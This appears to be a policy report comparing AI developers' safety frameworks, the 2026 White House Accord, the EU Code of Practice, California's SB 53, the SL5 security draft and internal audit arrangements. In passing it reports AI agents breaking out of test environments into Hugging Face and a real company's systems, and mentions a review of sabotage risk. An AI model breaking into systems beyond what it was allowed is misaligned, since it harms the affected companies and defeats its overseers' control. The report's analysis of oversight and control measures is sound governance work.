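AI developers have mostly written their own terms for oversight, whereas the US government spent years negotiating with TikTok over who would watch its American business. The developers' terms appear in voluntary documents called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describe how a company will manage catastrophic risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve have done so, and six have not.

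### How twelve safety frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from zero for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. A score of 25 per cent means sparse details, and 75 per cent means substantial detail with minor gaps. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, which cover who makes decisions and who checks them, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

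Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. On governance, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35 per cent and Google DeepMind 12 per cent. Most developers could promise much more on governance by adopting commitments their rivals have already made. A company that matched the best commitment on each criterion would score 75 per cent, compared with the median of 20 per cent.

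| What the study looked for | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft, 25%; the other eight, zero |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Meta, 25%; Amazon, 10%; the other nine, zero |
| A board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic, 25%; the other nine, 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42, 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI, 10%; the other seven, including OpenAI, zero |
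| Outside audit or review | G42, 90% | Anthropic, 75%; OpenAI, 50%; Cohere, 25% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | All twelve, zero |

Anthropic lost marks on the first criterion because its framework did not make clear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions or challenges the people who make them. The problem goes beyond wording, because the officer both approves releases and judges compliance. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90 per cent as an advisory committee but only 50 per cent for its ability to challenge managers, who can make decisions without it.

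Internal audit scores are low even among the leaders. Microsoft promises "independent internal audit", but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks of AI or only check that staff had followed procedures. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises audits of compliance with its policy, but such audits could confirm that it had followed every step without showing whether its safeguards worked.

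The study has two conflicts of interest, neither of them hidden. Its authors did the work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and G42 scored highest on two of the criteria above. Three of the authors had also helped write the model of good practice that the criteria come from. Neither conflict casts much doubt on the zeros, because anyone can check whether a framework mentions an internal auditor, and the authors published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

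A more serious limitation is that the scores measure only what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its board committee, yet the committee's first known involvement in the 2026 Hugging Face incident came about eight weeks after staff noticed the first warning sign.

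### How the frameworks have changed

Two developers rewrote their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but the new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell which body to ask whether anyone approved a risky release. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. The companies may have changed only their documents, not their practices, but they published no clear justification that would let outsiders tell.

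The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The current version keeps the Responsible Scaling Officer, so Anthropic would probably score about the same for having one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new power to demand outside reviews might raise Anthropic's other governance scores, but the officer has weaker rules to enforce. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework.

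### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, which adds that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text. Each company agrees to four layers of controls and audits:

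1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

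In the 2025 study, none of the six companies scored above 25 per cent for internal audit, and only OpenAI did for a board committee. The Accord therefore asks most of them for bodies that their published frameworks barely mentioned.

The internal team comes closest to the oversight role that a company like Tarn needs. Companies must "empower" this team, but the Accord does not list its powers, so the team could have the authority to stop a training run or only to write a memo about it. The Accord also does not require the team to be separate from the engineers who built the controls. If Tarn gave the job to the people who run its monitoring software, they would be checking their own work, and Tarn could still claim to have kept its promise.

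The team must also ensure that problems are "remediated", but it should leave the repairs to the engineers so that it doesn't later have to judge its own work.

The Accord's best feature is that the board committee is supposed to hear from internal auditors as well as executives, so a manager should not be able to keep a bad finding from the directors. At OpenAI in June 2026, the decision to let the hacking test continue stayed with the on-call staff. But the Accord sets no deadline for reporting, and a committee that hears about an incident at its next quarterly meeting cannot help stop it.

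The four layers do not mention suppliers. The first covers a company's models wherever they run, so it would apply to a Claude model that broke into a real company's systems from one of Irregular's test environments. But its wording concerns how models behave rather than who has access to them, so a signatory could satisfy it without asking how a labelling vendor vets its workers or whether a cloud provider's engineers could copy the weights.

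The Accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet to agree on standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will help decide what the auditors look for. They know the technology better than anyone else, but they also share an interest in standards that none of them will fail.

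The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October, Trump announced the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The group's report could recommend turning the Accord into law, although Crowell & Moring say the administration has moved towards lighter regulation.

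OpenAI has taken the clearest public step so far. It presents its November programme of outside assessments as fulfilling the Accord, and it already had a board committee. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its records, but that review was prompted by the July incidents. Both steps bring in outside evaluators but don't create the internal team.

### What makes an outside auditor independent

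The Accord requires an "independent" auditor but does not define "independent". This is the main criticism in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune opinion article by the chief executive of the security assessment firm Schellman. Desai points out that the signatories did not specify who is qualified to assess them or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

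Her example is a firm that accepts a narrow assignment, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm had helped design the controls, it would be judging its own work. If the assignment left out the main risks, customers might still take the report as approval of the whole system. OpenAI set a similarly narrow scope for METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack.

Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality checks. She also favours accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so it would probably gain customers if developers had to use accredited firms. Her criticism of the Accord is still correct, because its text contains no such definition.

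Her remedies would not solve the whole problem. FedRAMP's assessors are accredited, but cloud companies still choose and pay them. An AI developer could likewise replace one accredited assessor with another who was less critical. Tarn could reduce this risk by having its board committee choose the assessor, approve the scope of the assessment and explain any change of firm.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

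The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, those serious enough to affect society as a whole. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and giving its safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain Commitment 8, the part that bears most directly on oversight, in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. A signatory must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing whether its risk management works, from identifying risks to monitoring them. The results go to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for overseeing systemic risk. The company decides whether its own staff or an outside firm does the assessment.

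Documenting responsibility would make it much easier to answer questions like Representative Casar's about who was responsible for Irregular's network logs. If Commitment 8 led Tarn to keep a sufficiently detailed record, its board could look up who was responsible and ask what they had done. But the commitment would not prevent Tarn from giving the responsibility to someone whose bonus depended on the next release.

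A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

This gives the published promises some force, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. A developer can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures", but it breaks a promise to inspect every testing firm before each evaluation if it forgets even once. The fine is also small for the largest developers. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 16 minutes. A public finding that the company had broken its promises might harm it more than the fine.

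SB 53 could still strengthen the Accord. If a signatory wrote the internal team and its powers into its SB 53 framework, California might be able to enforce what was a voluntary promise.

| Measure | Does it name an officer? | Does it define independence? | Does it reach suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No; it requires an internal team and a board committee | No | The four layers do not mention them |
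| EU Code, Commitment 8 | No; the company must document who is responsible | No; the company chooses how to arrange the assessment | Only through the company's own risk management |
| California's fines under SB 53 | They apply to whatever post the company's framework creates | They apply to whatever safeguards the framework promises | They apply to whatever the framework promises about suppliers |

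### The SL5 draft standard

Unlike these measures, a draft security standard published in March 2026 sets rules for who may enter the room where the weights are. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to resist attacks by the most capable governments by 2028 or 2029. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion to spend.

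The standard is voluntary, and version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. It adds requirements to NIST's SP 800-53 controls. Its contributors include OpenAI's CISO, Anthropic's deputy CISO and the chief technology officer of Irregular. They know what is practical, but they also work for companies the standard would apply to. The draft does not claim that they endorse all of it.

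Under the standard, the most sensitive models would run on a network with no outside connections. The network's equipment would sit in "Red Zones", sealed areas based on the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The models' weights would be in smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside that network, where only tested and approved software could run.

Every position at the company gets one of five sensitivity levels. At the top are custodians, who have the closest access to the weights and undergo the strictest vetting. Three rules determine what they and the suppliers may do:

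- Two people must authorise critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian.
- Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Everyone else, including a vendor's staff, needs a custodian as an escort throughout the visit, and the company must log everything they do.

A custodian can therefore stop an operation by refusing to approve it. But custodians take part in the work, so they are operators rather than overseers. If two custodians agreed to break a rule, someone else would have to discover this from the logs.

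The escort rule resembles Microsoft's digital escort system but closes one of its gaps. The network would not be connected to the internet, so an engineer in another country would have to come to the site instead of sending commands to an escort remotely. However, the draft does not require the escort to understand the engineer's work, so even a well-vetted escort could miss a harmful component, just as Microsoft's escorts could miss a harmful command.

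The standard reaches further down the supply chain than the Accord does. Developers must keep an inventory of suppliers showing how critical each one is, and assess them continuously against the same criteria. The main contractor must pass its security duties on to its subcontractors, and the developer must look into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. An outside company's staff who develop critical components also receive sensitivity levels. If Tarn's labelling vendor passed work to a subcontractor, Tarn would have to know about the subcontractor and not just trust the vendor's contract. But the draft does not explain how Tarn could get evidence from a company it has no contract with.

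Under the draft, hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so a thief could not remove a large model quickly even if every monitor failed. If Tarn's weights took up two terabytes and the limit was 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 231 days, even with no legitimate traffic. But each company sets its own limit, and researchers who want their results sooner will ask for a higher one. The draft does not specify who decides on such requests, though that person would have considerable authority over security.

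### A company officer in place of a government accreditor

The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The government must accredit those rooms, but Thiergart and colleagues assign accreditation to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. They also replace government security clearances with the company's own vetting.

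The most obvious loss is the security officer's independence. A chief security officer who refuses to accredit a new data centre may delay a training run that the chief executive has promised to investors. The draft's rules on facilities do not protect the officer from dismissal or a pay cut. The officer may also have helped plan the building, and would then be judging their own decisions. Federal authorizing officials avoid this conflict because they cannot own the systems they approve.

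Using a site security manager could be worse. The draft does not specify which company must employ the manager, so if Tarn rented the building from its cloud provider, the manager might work for the provider. The provider could then accredit its own site, even though Tarn was supposed to check the provider.

A company accreditor also has more room to interpret the rules, because the standard applies only a subset of the intelligence directive. A site that must prevent the theft of weights may need different measures from one that must also prevent sabotage. This flexibility is sensible, since some of the original rules may not suit a data centre. But an officer under pressure could choose the less demanding subset and still call the building accredited, whereas a defence contractor would need the government's approval.

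The standard also lacks an inspector like DCSA, which can compare defence contractors and penalise them. A chief security officer sees only one company, and its chief executive can overrule the officer.

The Task Force acknowledges some of these weaknesses. It calls its vetting scheme "the strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances. Companies would use a disclosure form modelled on the government's and add interviews for the two highest levels, but they could draw only on sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The Task Force asks whether this is enough against a foreign intelligence service, or whether developers need classified contracts, government information or new laws. Its three main open questions do not include who should accredit the buildings.

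With a company accreditor, a developer can start now without waiting for a new law, and its security chief probably knows more about AI data centres than a government inspector does. Government accreditation would also depend on having enough inspectors, which has been a problem for DCSA. A reasonable compromise would be for the company's officer to prepare the case for accreditation and for someone outside the company to decide. A government body would be the most independent choice, but an outside assessor chosen by the board would still be better than an officer approving their own building.

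### In-house, shared and outsourced internal audit

Internal audit could provide some of this checking without government involvement. Schuett argued in 2023 that AI developers need it. Gomez and colleagues consider how to set it up, and they divide the work into three levels. Model-level audits test whether the company is right about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. System-level audits examine the technology around the model, such as access controls, logs and weight protection. Governance-level audits check whether the right people make decisions and hear about problems.

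System-level audits would have covered most of the supplier failures of 2026. An auditor could have tested whether Irregular's environments had a route to the internet, or whether the biological filters worked on the labelling platforms. Governance-level audits are cheaper and less disruptive, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies and lists of risks but had not fixed known weaknesses that the attackers then used.

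The choice of who does the audits affects what they can see and how freely they can report it.

| Arrangement | Access and knowledge | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house: employees do the audits | They know the systems and can follow repairs over time, but may have to learn how to audit | Sensitive material stays inside the company | They can report to the board, but outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
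| Shared: an internal head of audit brings in specialists | The company's knowledge is combined with outside expertise | The most sensitive material can stay with the internal staff | Outside specialists add credibility, but it may be unclear who is responsible for a finding |
| Outsourced: another firm does nearly everything | The firm knows how to audit and sees other companies, but knows less about the developer's systems | The developer must share secrets widely or limit what the auditors see | The firm looks independent, but may also want to sell the developer other services |

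Gomez and colleagues think that keeping an internal head of audit who can call on outside specialists gives developers the most flexibility. They base this on auditing standards and experience in other industries, not on a trial at AI developers. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outside auditors, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

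Under the shared arrangement, the company may protect its secrets by letting only its own auditors inspect the most sensitive evidence and giving the specialists written answers. METR worked largely this way when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that models might sabotage the company's work, relying mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions. An outside expert can find a contradiction in such answers, but cannot easily discover that an answer is wrong. If Tarn used this arrangement, its specialists should at least be able to choose a few answers at random and see the evidence behind them.

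### The limits of internal audit

Schuett warned that senior management can capture the auditors, and Gomez and colleagues repeat his concern about preserving real independence at fast-moving companies led by their founders. Even without an open threat, a head of audit who wants a larger team or a better job elsewhere in the company may learn which findings annoy the people who can provide them. The board is supposed to prevent this by controlling the head's appointment and budget. It will find that harder if the founders dominate it or the directors know too little about AI to recognise a softened report.

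The shortage of qualified people makes capture more likely, because an auditor who can assess an AI company's safeguards has often come from the team that built them. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period so that people do not audit controls they recently designed. Tarn might also have to stop auditors from returning to their old teams too soon, because an auditor who hopes to work for a manager soon has a reason not to criticise that manager.

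Audits can also be too slow. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year. Anthropic's biological filters were off on the labelling platforms for eleven months, so an annual audit could have missed it entirely. Auditors can do a less thorough review in six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a week of the hacking tests resuming.

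Continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time, would be better at catching some of these failures. Tarn could send a harmless test request through each vendor's platform every day and alert the auditors if the filter did not respond. This requires expensive tools and specialists, and people must supervise the tests. More frequent ordinary audits also take engineers away from their work, including safety work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the areas of highest risk or for the period after a serious incident.

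Tarn's auditors could inspect a testing firm or a cloud provider only if Tarn had negotiated contract terms like those that DORA requires. Even then, their job would be to report what they found, and someone else would have to suspend the testing firm's accounts.
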